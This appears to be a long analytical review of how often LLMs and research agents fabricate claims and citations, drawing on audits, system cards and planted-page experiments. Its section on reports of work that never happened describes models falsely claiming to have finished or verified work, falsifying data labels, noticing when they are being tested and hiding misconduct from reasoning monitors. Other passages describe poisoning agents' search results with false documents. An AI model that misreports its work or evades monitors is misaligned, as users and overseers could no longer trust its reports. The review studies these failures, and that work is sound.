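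Models invent sources much more often when asked for references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) counted a reference as fabricated if a bibliographic search could not find its title. GPT-5.5 gave fabricated references in 14.5% of its responses and Claude Opus 4.8 in 10.2%. Opus declined to answer 52.1% of the time, so 21% of the references it did provide were fabricated.

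Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They found that search results supported most claims, but some claims came from results that the answer did not cite. Claims without support in any search result were often inaccurate. When the researchers gave 1,000 of the users' prompts to one model from each company, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Citation audits can miss many errors in answers written without searching, because those answers may have no citations to check.

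The newest models named in these audits came out in May 2026. Support rates vary widely between studies, even for the same period. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of how AI search tools select and cite websites, reports an audit from that year that found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 atomic claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, 23% to 61% of claims failed for the proprietary models. Differences in the questions, the method of pairing claims with sources, and the strictness of the judge could all contribute to the gap.

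### How far the results apply to technical questions

Few of these questions resemble a request to repair a scanner. Of the audits described here, only the link study reports results for a broad technical field. In ExpertQA, 6.1% of links in engineering and technology were dead, compared with 8.2% overall and 11.4% in theology. The technical category covers all of engineering, though, and most of that field is far better documented than an obsolete scanner. *LiveResearchBench* includes technical support tasks, but Wang and colleagues counted citation errors only in market analysis and wide information gathering.

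Technical answers also depend more on exact wording. *PaperAsk* is the closest comparison because it required exact numbers, captions and identifiers, many of them from PDFs. Its results suggest that a model given the whole scanner manual would make far fewer mistakes than one given only a search snippet, if the manual contained the answer.

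## Audits of whole research runs: how early errors carry forward

An audit of citations covers only the finished answer, so it would miss the scanner agent's search for errors that `legacy_wake` causes. To catch steps like that, researchers have to examine the plans, searches and interim summaries too. Zhan and colleagues did this for six deep research agents, using a test called DeepHalluBench. More than a fifth of each agent's claims were fabricated or misattributed, but fewer than 2% of planned actions were based on an earlier hallucination.

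### How the audit works

Five of the six agents are commercial products (Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok) that show their progress on a web page, mostly without a structured log. The sixth is an open-source agent from Salesforce. For the commercial agents, Zhan and colleagues used software and a language model to turn each page into a series of loops in which the agent plans, searches and summarises. They then checked the result against the original page by hand.

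A language model divides the plans into atomic actions, and the summaries and final report into atomic claims. Its instructions exclude statements with words such as "may", "likely" or "seems". If the scanner agent had noted that the file "may need" `legacy_wake=on`, the audit would not have counted the claim, even if the agent later relied on it.

To check a claim, software splits the retrieved pages into 15-sentence passages and selects up to five that best match the claim. A small model, trained to recognise when one text implies another, accepts the claim if it is more than 99% confident. Otherwise a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, decides. The software first checks claims in the final report against only the pages they cite, and interim claims against everything the agent retrieved. If an interim claim fails, DeepSeek-V3.2 compares it with the agent's earlier supported claims. The software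 stores claims that pass the checks against the pages as supported findings.

Next, a language model checks each of the agent's actions. It is given the user's question, the agent's earlier actions and the most relevant findings from the store. It can mark the action as a departure from what the user asked, such as a search for a different scanner, or as propagation, such as the search for errors that `legacy_wake` causes.

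### Many unsupported claims, few affected actions

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Both | Actions built on hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% | 0.9% |

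(The totals come from unrounded figures. Grok does not display its plans.)

Four of the agents have almost the same error total and differ mainly in the type of error. OpenAI's agent fabricated more claims than Perplexity's but misattributed fewer. Perplexity's errors would be less harmful on average to someone following repair instructions, because misattribution is the milder error.

The propagation rates imply about 0.1 to 0.9 affected actions in a run of 50 actions, and 0.3 to 2.7 in a run of 155, the average for the twenty human-checked runs. The rates are probably low partly because many fabricated claims are details that no later search depends on. Others appear only in the final report, after the agent has finished searching.

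### Why the rates may not be typical

The questions are harder than average. Zhan and colleagues started with 322 questions from three existing tests and ran two other open-source agents on them. They kept the 75 with the highest average hallucination scores and added 25 that they had altered to have no answer. Ordinary questions would probably produce lower rates.

The selection also offers some evidence on niche subjects. Three-quarters of the candidate questions on geography and the environment made the final set, a much larger share than in popular fields such as science and technology. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the facts. But the category had few candidates, and a broad subject label does not show whether a particular question is niche.

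The audit can examine only what the companies display. An agent may keep plans or notes that are never shown, and the audit would miss an error that began in them.

Automated grading adds further uncertainty. The claim check matched human labels for 95.2% of claims in FEVER, a test based on Wikipedia, and for 87.3% in SciFact-Open, a test of scientific claims. There was no such benchmark for propagation, so two annotators reviewed about 8,800 actions and claims from the twenty runs, which were not part of the final test. They found discrepancies in 71% of the items in the first round. After Zhan and colleagues revised the judge's instructions, the share fell to 46% and then to about 4%. The annotators appear to have used the same runs each time, so the judge may make more mistakes on new ones.

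Even 4% is more than twice the highest propagation rate. Even a few propagation errors among the remaining mistakes could change that rate considerably. The twenty runs also contained few examples to test the judge on, since at a rate of 1% they would include only about 31 propagated actions.

### Where chains of errors begin

Zhan and colleagues also traced how errors were connected in runs by the Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce agents, the only ones that showed enough of their interim work. They linked two hallucinated claims if a language model judged that the earlier one implied the later one, and linked a hallucinated claim to any action based on it. In the Gemini and OpenAI runs, over 57% of the errors that triggered others occurred in the first third. Salesforce's agent had fewer early triggers, and over 40% of its errors occurred in the last third.

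This is compatible with the low propagation rate, which is a share of all planned actions. The 57% is a share of the errors that triggered others, and many of those errors may have led only to further claims. Suppose a run has 155 planned actions and 31 fabricated claims, five of which trigger later errors. If three of the five occur in the first third of the run, 60% of the triggers are early. If the later errors are four claims and two actions, the propagation rate is only 1.3% (2 of 155).

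The links are inferred dependencies and do not prove that one error caused another. If a false statement appears in both an interim summary and the final report, the repetition could count as a link, because a statement implies itself. Two linked false claims could also come from the same misread page.

Early errors are also more likely to count as triggers because more errors can follow them. If errors were spread evenly over a run and every pair were equally likely to be linked, the earlier error of a linked pair would fall in the first third of the run 1 − (2/3)² = 56% of the time, close to the 57% that Zhan and colleagues report. If their method links only neighbouring errors, the figure expected by chance would be closer to one third, and 57% would be more striking. They describe the linked errors as "successive", which could mean neighbouring errors or any two errors in order. The finding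 is therefore weak evidence that early errors do more damage than late ones.

### Early and repeated evidence

The same audit checked which retrieved passages the agents used. Software grouped similar passages into clusters and ranked the clusters by their relevance to the question. A cluster counted as used if any of its passages supported a claim the agent made. An agent's neglect score was higher if it ignored a large, relevant cluster but used less relevant ones.

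The agents used far fewer passages as runs went on and tended to neglect more of them, even when the later pages were more relevant. Zhan and colleagues call this the anchor effect and suggest that agents may stop attending to new information once their context is full of initial findings. If the scanner agent had settled on the procedure for the older Linux release, a page about the current release found an hour later might have had little influence. But an agent that already has most of its answer needs less from later pages, so some of the decline may be reasonable.

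The agents also used large clusters more often than small ones. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters in each run, they ignored 84% of the small clusters and 74% of the large ones. All six agents showed this difference. Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents are more likely to use information that is repeated, and call this homogeneity bias.

The scoring method could produce this result without any such preference. A cluster counts as used if any of its passages supports a claim, so larger clusters have more chances to count. If every passage independently had a 16% chance of supporting a claim, agents would ignore 84% of clusters with one passage and 71% of clusters with two. Passages in the same cluster resemble each other, so their chances are not independent, but the gap still does not establish a bias.

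Whatever the cause, the pattern is bad for niche questions, because the only forum post with a working fix would form a small cluster, while a common but outdated procedure could fill a large one. A better model may not solve the problem. When Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent, both patterns remained about as strong on 20 questions.

### Questions with no answer

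Zhan and colleagues made the 25 unanswerable questions by taking questions that had answers and changing a detail in each, such as a date, a quantity or a person's attribute, so that nothing met all the conditions. They spent about half an hour checking each one. The correct response was to report that no answer existed. They compared the results with those from 25 difficult questions that did have answers.

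| Agent | Answerable questions answered correctly | Altered questions rejected | Answerable questions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 of 25 | 0 of 25 | about 7 of 25 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 7 | about 4 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 8 | about 13 |
| Qwen | 0 | 18 | about 12 |
| Grok | 6 | 2 | about 3 |
| Salesforce | 0 | 20 | about 20 |

The last column is calculated from the overall rejection rates. It may be off by a few questions, because Zhan and colleagues ran each question twice and accepted a correct response from either run.

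Salesforce's agent did best on the altered questions, but it rejected answerable ones just as often, so the scanner's owner could learn almost nothing from its report that no fix existed. Gemini never rejected an altered question. Zhan and colleagues say OpenAI and Perplexity distinguished between the two kinds, but Perplexity seems to have rejected more answerable questions than altered ones. OpenAI rejected about three more altered questions than answerable ones, and Qwen about six more. With 25 questions of each kind, even these differences could be due to chance.

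### Finding the step where an error began

To correct an agent, developers need to know which step went wrong first. For the 50 questions with short answers, Zhan and colleagues had a language model read each failed run, with its errors marked, and pick the earliest error that made the final answer wrong. For most agents, this was often a fabricated claim in an interim summary. Commercial agents also made up answers at the end of runs in which the audit had detected no hallucination.

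Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentHallu* that language models are not very good at identifying the step that caused a hallucination. They collected 693 runs from seven kinds of agent on tasks in general knowledge, science, mathematics and tool use. The runs averaged 7.6 steps, and 443 contained a hallucination. In one, the agent assigned three regions to the wrong labels in its first step, then passed the mistake to a Python program, which returned a wrong answer.

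The researchers define the responsible step as the earliest one that, if corrected, would have made the final answer right. Ten annotators identified these steps using the correct answers, along with solutions drafted by language models. They initially agreed in 98.9% of cases on whether a run contained a hallucination, but in only 77.9% on which step was responsible.

The best of 13 language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the responsible step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 found it in 32.7%. Its accuracy was 40.3% on runs of up to five steps and 23.9% on runs of eleven or more. Errors in the use of tools were the hardest to locate, with an average of 11.6% for the five proprietary models. (The paper's introduction gives this average as Gemini 2.5 Pro's own score, which was 14.6%.)

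These scores understate how well the models would do on ordinary runs, because Liu, Yang and colleagues removed every run on which four language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, had agreed. But a deep research run can have twenty times as many steps as these runs. The judge in DeepHalluBench had an easier task because the errors were already marked, but people still need to confirm its choices of the step responsible.

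### Fabrication as a share of all failures

Hallucination is only one way a research run can go wrong. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), researchers at the electronics company OPPO classified the failures in about 1,000 reports. They used five language models to generate categories, then merged and refined these with human experts. The final scheme has 14 categories in three groups: reasoning (28% of failures), retrieval (33%) and generation (39%).

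The largest category, at 18.95% of failures, is "strategic content fabrication", which covers terms, methods and references that look professional but have no factual support. The researchers write that agents do this to create an illusion of rigour, but no one can establish that purpose from a report alone. The next largest category is failure to gather enough outside information, at 16.3%. Failure to cross-check important or conflicting facts makes up 8.7%.

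The 19% is fabrication's share of failures, not of reports or claims. It would rise if agents stopped making other kinds of mistakes, even if they fabricated as much as before. It is therefore not comparable with the 9.8% to 15.1% of claims that Zhan and colleagues classed as fabricated.

The OPPO researchers also found that fabrication was associated with poor retrieval, which fits the gap-filling account. Their tasks may have encouraged fabrication, because experts had rewritten the requests to specify each report's length, scope and format, much as AutoDoc's instructions required seven sections.

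### Changing one finding and rerunning the rest

Audits can show that errors occur together, but to test whether an early error causes a late one, researchers have to change one thing in a run and see how the rest turns out.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested deep research agents in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion, generated documents that supported it, and added these to the agents' search results without publishing them on the web. The main experiment paired each of two open-source agent frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three language models.

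An average of 54.7% of the reports adopted the false conclusion when a document supporting it had been planted, compared with none when it had not. Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five models, including the three in the experiment, identified as misleading when checking each one individually.

The agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when it entered at the start, 44.2% when it entered during the research, and 85.5% when it entered just before the final writing. They probably adopted early falsehoods less often because they still had time to find contrary evidence. WebThinker, which compresses what it finds and edits its report section by section, adopted 27.7% of the early falsehoods, compared with 53.3% for DeerFlow. When the falsehood entered just before the final writing, WebThinker adopted it slightly more often than DeerFlow did.

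Repetition had little effect on these agents. Adoption peaked at 61.0% with three planted documents and was 58.3% with five. The effect was larger for Google's Gemini research agent, where adoption rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three. The evidence that agents prefer repeated information is therefore mixed.

A document's form mattered more. Falsehoods written as research papers succeeded 61.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those written as social posts. If agents treat true information the same way, a correct forum post may have less influence than a wrong statement in a formal document.

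An agent that adopts a planted conclusion is repeating a source, not inventing anything. The experiment shows that a false finding can survive into the final report, but it doesn't measure how often an agent's own inventions do.

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, followed a changed fact more closely. They gave agents questions that require two or three successive searches, altered one fact in the retrieved text, and let the agents continue. The agents ran on two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

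| Search at which the fact changed | Cases | Correct answer | Changed fact in a wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 311 | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Second | 168 | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| Third | 48 | 27% | 17% | 56% |

When the researchers altered a fact at the first or second search, the agents usually still reached the correct answer. When the agents failed, they gave a different wrong answer more often than they repeated the altered fact. In one case, the researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in a question about a country's president, and the agent reported that the president's name was not available. Checking the final answer for the altered fact would have missed this error.

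The agent also seldom carried the altered fact into its later searches, doing so in 19 of the 301 cases that had a later query (about 6%). This is consistent with the low propagation rates in DeepHalluBench, although the 6% is a share of cases rather than actions.

The agents could recover partly because the original text remained available to later searches. On a niche question, there may be no second page to correct the first. The drop at the third search is hard to interpret because those cases all came from the harder of the two question sets. Pothuru and colleagues also did not rerun the searches with the fact unaltered, so some of the failures may have been unrelated to the change.

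In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran agents on the same tasks with and without one wrong value in the first tool call, such as Manchester instead of London in a weather request. Over 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models, the error rate was 52.4% without the wrong value and 74.5% with it. The tools were simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and shops, so the size of the effect may not carry over to web research. The scoring was also strict, because a run failed unless the agent noticed the wrong value and made a correct call.

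The grading method almost hid the effect. When three language models graded the same runs by majority vote, the error rate appeared to rise by only 2.5 points, because they were comparing the answers with task descriptions that did not include the correct values. The judge in DeepHalluBench is given the retrieved pages, which should help it avoid this mistake.

Researchers have also begun to change an agent's plans and individual steps. *AgentPerturb* (2026) alters the plan an agent carries over from earlier work. In one case, the altered plan omitted a figure the agent needed for a calculation about a company takeover. The agent searched a presentation only for the figure the plan still mentioned, without rereading the document or asking the user. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step in a failed run and reruns everything after it, which could test whether the steps annotators marked in *AgentHallu*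 were responsible. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from the search results and replays the run from there, which could show whether an early page has more influence than a later one.

The experiments by Zhu, Pothuru and Gurram all changed a source, a retrieved fact or a tool call, rather than the agent's own notes. A direct test of propagation would rerun an agent from the same point with and without an invented detail, such as `legacy_wake=on`, in its interim summary.

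## Deployed systems: developers' measurements and documented cases

In the experiments on research runs, the researchers planted the false details themselves. Developers can also count the errors their products make in ordinary use, and they publish some of the results in system cards, the safety-testing documents that accompany new models. In OpenAI's August 2025 test with browsing on, 4.5% of the claims by GPT-5's reasoning model contained an error. In later cards, the company reports further improvement, mostly relative to the previous model, and also measures how often models report work they have not done. An AI search tool can also mislead its user by accurately quoting a false web page.

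### Errors in everyday ChatGPT conversations

For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave four models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. A language model with web access then extracted the claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the card, gives the results:

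| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 (fast) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

In the first two columns, a claim counts if it contains any error, but a response counts only if it contains a major one. The reasoning model's responses averaged about 7.5 claims each, including about 0.34 wrong ones. If errors were independent, about 29% of its responses would contain at least one error. The real share is lower if errors cluster, but it can't be below 4.8%. The distinction between any error and a major one matters to the scanner's owner because a grader could easily treat one wrong line in a configuration file as minor.

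Human checkers agreed with the grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. But if the grader were wrong in even a fifth of the disagreements, 5% of its verdicts would be mistaken, more than the error rate it measured for the reasoning model.

The rates also depend on the questions and on access to the web. Without web access, the same reasoning model gave wrong answers to 40% of the questions in SimpleQA. OpenAI says ChatGPT browses by default but many requests from other companies' software do not use browsing, so the rates in the table do not describe every product built on these models.

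### Conversations that users had flagged

OpenAI has since moved to a harder sample, made up of conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company removed identifying details from these conversations and had the new model answer. It did the same for GPT-5.6 and for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI warns that error rates on such conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use.

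| New model | Compared with | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct, responses with an error 3% less frequent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors, the flagged error repeated significantly less often |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors, the flagged error repeated significantly less often |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September 2026, also made substantially fewer errors than their predecessors. Errors fell most at the settings that allow the least reasoning.

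GPT-5.5's two figures differ because it makes more claims per response than GPT-5.4. Suppose GPT-5.4 made ten claims per response and got 5% of them wrong. If errors were independent, 40% of its responses would contain at least one. A model whose claims were 23% less likely to be wrong would have an error rate of 3.85%, but if it made 12 or 13 claims per response, 38% to 40% of its responses would still contain an error. The smaller improvement, in the share of responses with an error, is more relevant to someone following a repair procedure, who may need every step to be right.

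The way OpenAI chose the conversations probably favours new models. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 10% of questions, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of questions the first had failed, the first would do terribly and the second would fail about 10% of the time. Real models share many weaknesses, so the actual effect is smaller. It applies most directly to the measure of whether a new model repeats the flagged error.

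OpenAI does not name the grader for these tests or say whether search was on. Outsiders can't rerun the tests because the conversations are private. The results are useful for judging whether OpenAI's models are improving on questions its users have struggled with, but they don't give an error rate for web research.

Anthropic ran all three of its factual hallucination tests for Claude Mythos Preview without web search or other tools, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card. The tests measure the model's recall and whether it admits ignorance, so a good score would not show that it correctly reports what it reads in a manual.

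### Reports of work that never happened

A model can also be wrong about its own work. The scanner agent might tell the user that it had tested `legacy_wake=on` when it had not, or that it had read the manual's full list of options when it had seen only a snippet. Either claim would give the user a reason to trust a setting that does not work. A citation audit would miss both claims because no web page could confirm or refute them. To find the error, someone would have to compare the answer with the agent's trajectory.

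OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken and reported finishing tasks it had not finished. To reduce this in GPT-5, the company trained the model on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In some of these tasks, OpenAI switched off the browsing tool or made it return errors, because earlier models had invented information when the tool was unreliable. It then measured the share of responses that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, which it calls deception:

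| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These tests closely resemble the training tasks, and the training seems to have helped most in the situations it covered. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, which other researchers designed to test whether models abstain when a question is unanswerable or badly posed. GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

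OpenAI also used a monitor to check the models' written reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On OpenAI's test data, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it detected 84% of the deceptive cases. The only category that became more common in GPT-5 was leaving out citations despite an instruction to include them. In many of these cases, the model had no relevant source, so leaving out the citation was better than citing a page that did not support the claim.

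Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4, according to the news article *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*. Because the task was impossible, these rates don't show how often GPT-5.5 misreports ordinary programming work. The contents list of the GPT-5.5 card places Apollo's evaluation under "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance), so someone who read only OpenAI's section on hallucinations would miss it.

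The same article reports a similar weakness on AA-Omniscience. Of the questions GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to about 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. This test measures something different from Apollo's, but on both tests GPT-5.5 often did not report that it could not do what the user asked.

To evaluate GPT-5.6, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 write the last reply, and compared the two models. GPT-5.6 misreported completed work about 30% less often. This estimate is rough because OpenAI tested many categories without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and when it used the same method to estimate GPT-5.5's known rates, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations should cancel some of that error.

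In one incident from OpenAI's internal use, GPT-5.6 edited a research draft to say that an equation had been "computed and verified", although it knew that this had not happened. When challenged, the model found that the script assigned the expected value, which the integral had never produced. Anyone who ran the script would have got the right number and could have taken it as confirmation.

GPT-6 Astra did considerably better than GPT-5.6 Sol in two of OpenAI's tests. In the first, OpenAI gives a model a task that would normally require search, makes the search tool unavailable and counts the answers that don't mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra. Sol also misreported its work about four times as often in coding tasks that OpenAI had chosen because they tempt models to do so. A tenfold difference could mean a fall from 50% to 5% or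 from 1% to 0.1%, which would affect users very differently. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions that its products include to prevent such behaviour.

Apollo also tested Astra, but the main published comparison comes from a different task, helping with simulated research. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld corrections. Apollo does not regard the low rate as strong evidence, because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest setting.

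Monitoring the model's reasoning has also become less reliable. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the share flagged for low-severity problems, such as overclaiming success, fell from 19.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.6% with Astra. OpenAI based these flags on the models' reasoning, but it also reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misconduct. Some of the decline may therefore have occurred because the monitor missed more problems with Astra.

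In the GPT-5.6 tests, when tools were unavailable, the model sometimes planned in its reasoning to disclose the problem but then presented unverified work as complete in its answer. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed this. The test with the missing search tool avoids that failure because it grades the final message.

### A Google update that never happened

In *The AI Slop Loop* (Search Engine Journal, 2026), Lily Ray, a specialist in how websites rank in search results, describes an error that began on the web. In 2025, she asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, for the latest news in her field. Its answer included a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", which Google had supposedly just released to reward deeper expertise.

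Ray recognised the mistake at once. Google had not named its core updates for years, it already had a search feature called "Perspectives", and nobody had contacted her about an update. She opened the two pages Perplexity cited. Both were AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs that confidently gave details of the nonexistent update.

Ray's working theory is that one AI-written article invented the detail, other sites copied it automatically, and AI search tools then found several pages that seemed to agree. She did not trace which page came first, but she established that the false posts existed, that Perplexity cited them, and that ChatGPT and Google's AI search features later described the update as real.

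If each post contained the details in the answer, Perplexity's citations would pass both a link test and a support check. The details were invented earlier, when another system wrote the posts. For Perplexity, this was the same as the case of the forum poster who makes up `legacy_wake` himself, except that the poster was probably a language model. An invented detail can thus move from one system's output into another system's evidence, where it looks like any other finding.

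When Ray questioned a model further, its answers seemed to acknowledge that the update had never happened. Similarly, models in the snowballing study could identify many of their own false claims when asked about them separately. Ray noticed the original error only because she knew the subject, and a less experienced user would have had little reason to ask again. Perplexity's chief executive saw her post about the incident and referred it to his head of search, but months later other AI tools were still repeating the story.

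### When one page is enough

In January 2026, Ray then planted a false story of her own, an AI-generated article on her blog about another nonexistent Google update, with the detail that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, presented the update as fact. As far as Ray could tell, her blog was the only source.

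When Ray asked about the pizza, the AI Overview connected the invented detail from her article to a real episode in 2024, when Google had struggled with searches about pizza. The combination was more convincing than either the false claim or the true fact alone. ChatGPT also repeated the story but noted that it did not match Google's official announcements. Ray deleted the article after other sites began to circulate it.

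A BBC journalist repeated the test on a personal site with little search traffic, posting an article that named him the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews all repeated the claim within a day, but Claude did not. Google replied that poor results can occur in "data voids", subjects on which the web has little reliable information, and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing for them.

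Ray argues that these systems treat repetition as agreement, but a single page was enough in her own test, which suggests that repetition is not necessary. The evidence that research agents prefer repeated information is mixed. An obscure technical subject is also a data void, so a single wrong post about an old scanner may have no more competing pages than the hot dog article did.

These cases prove that a false page can reach users through an AI search tool, and show how quickly it can happen, but we can't tell from them how often it does. Ray and the journalist picked subjects on which no other page would contradict them, and people write about successful tests more readily than failed ones, which would make the problem look more common than it is. However, Ray caught the invented update only because she was an expert, and many similar errors on less familiar subjects probably go unreported.

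According to a *New York Times* analysis cited in Ray's Search Engine Journal article, AI Overviews were accurate 91% of the time. Among the accurate answers, 56% linked to sources that did not fully support them, up from 37% with an earlier Gemini model. If the 91% and 56% figures describe the same set of answers, about 40% of all answers were both accurate and fully supported.

Ray calculates from the 91% that AI Overviews produce tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. But not every search produces an AI Overview, so the true number must be lower.

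### A correct answer followed by invented ones

In a thread on the forum of the search engine Mojeek, a user documented a mix of right and wrong statements on a technical question. The thread, *MDN's AI Help and lucid lies*, is named after an essay about a question-answering tool on MDN, a documentation site for web developers. As the user recalled it, one of the essay's points was that readers struggle to check answers on unfamiliar topics even when the answers have citations.

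The user had searched for how the privacy-focused Tor Browser prevents websites from identifying an Android phone by its screen size. Mojeek's summary began with the correct answer. Its third statement was true but irrelevant, because it concerned resizing the browser window, which is impossible on a phone. The user judged the remaining statements, including the conclusion, to be hallucinations.

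The user thought the summary went wrong by trying to include off-topic search results. This differs a little from filling a gap, since the model already had the answer and could have stopped after the first sentence. It is closer to AutoDoc's reference pages, where the instruction to fill every section led the model to invent a function. The fax program in the scanner example would be a similar distraction.

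The user said that about 90% of summaries contained at least one invented sentence. Mojeek's representative replied that almost everyone else who had given feedback had a different experience. Neither had counted a random sample, but the user had spent more than an hour checking individual statements, which few people would do for a search summary.

Mojeek accepted the example for testing and later released updates that it said improved the summaries, while warning that hallucinations would still occur. It also let users change the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. The feature was off by default, and fewer than 1% of searches used it. The summaries then ran on Mixtral, an old model by current standards.

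### How credible the cited sources are

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) measured how often chat assistants rely on poor sources, using 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. The claims covered health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine, and local affairs, with 20 in each area. For each claim, the researchers wrote three prompts from a user who wanted to check it and three from one who already believed it, then entered them into the assistants' public websites with search on.

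The researchers rated the sources mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades about 8,000 websites. They excluded unrated sites from the percentages in the first two columns below.

| Assistant | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources | Sources per conversation | Conversations citing disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
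| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

Only about 2% of GPT-5's rated sources had low credibility, but 15% of its conversations cited at least one disinformation site. GPT-5 cited more than three times as many sources per conversation as Perplexity, which gave it more chances to cite such a site.

Together, the assistants cited disinformation sites about 130 times on the war in Ukraine. Roughly three-quarters of these citations led to outlets with ties to Russian propaganda. Vykopal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such networks publish large amounts of false content to influence AI systems. Ray's marketing blogs seem to have had a similar influence by accident.

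GPT-4o gave slightly more low-credibility sources to users who already believed a claim (2.7%) than to users who wanted to check it (1.8%). The margins of error overlap, and Perplexity showed a small difference in the opposite direction. The prompt's wording may matter, but any effect is too small to establish from these data.

When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% when it did not. But GPT-5 switched reasoning on automatically, and it did so in only 58 of 600 conversations. Good sources may have been easier to find for the claims in those conversations, so the comparison does not show that reasoning caused the difference.

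The local claims are the closest this study comes to niche questions. Three of the four assistants had their lowest share of credible sources on these claims, and GPT-5 had its second lowest. The evidence is weak because there were only 20 claims, but it fits the idea that assistants use poorer sources when fewer pages cover a subject.

A website's reputation is a poor guide to whether a cited source suits a technical question. The researchers graded social media as "mixed" whatever a post contained. A hobbyist's site about old scanners would probably have no rating, so it would not count in the percentages. A manufacturer's official site would get the same grade whether the assistant cited the right manual or the manual for a different model.

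## Trials of checks by software and by readers

Software can check whether the link to a manual works and whether the manual contains a quoted sentence, but it can't easily tell whether the manual suits a particular scanner. Researchers have tested both checks, and have also tried reviewing each finding before an agent builds on it and training models to abstain. Errors fell in most of these trials, but each check catches only some kinds of error, and several need a lot of computation or lose some correct answers.

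### Checking links

After their audit of dead links, Rao and colleagues tested whether models could correct them. They gave three models 435 of the ExpertQA questions and a tool for checking the links in an answer. The models could replace bad links and check again. The tool labels a link live if the page loads, dead if the page is missing but archived, and "likely hallucinated" if it is missing and not archived. Any other response, such as a blocked request, counts as unknown.

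The paper gives one set of results in its text and another in its results table. The fourth column below adds the table's shares of dead and likely hallucinated links.

| Model | Bad links before | Bad links after (text) | Bad links after (table) | Unknown after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
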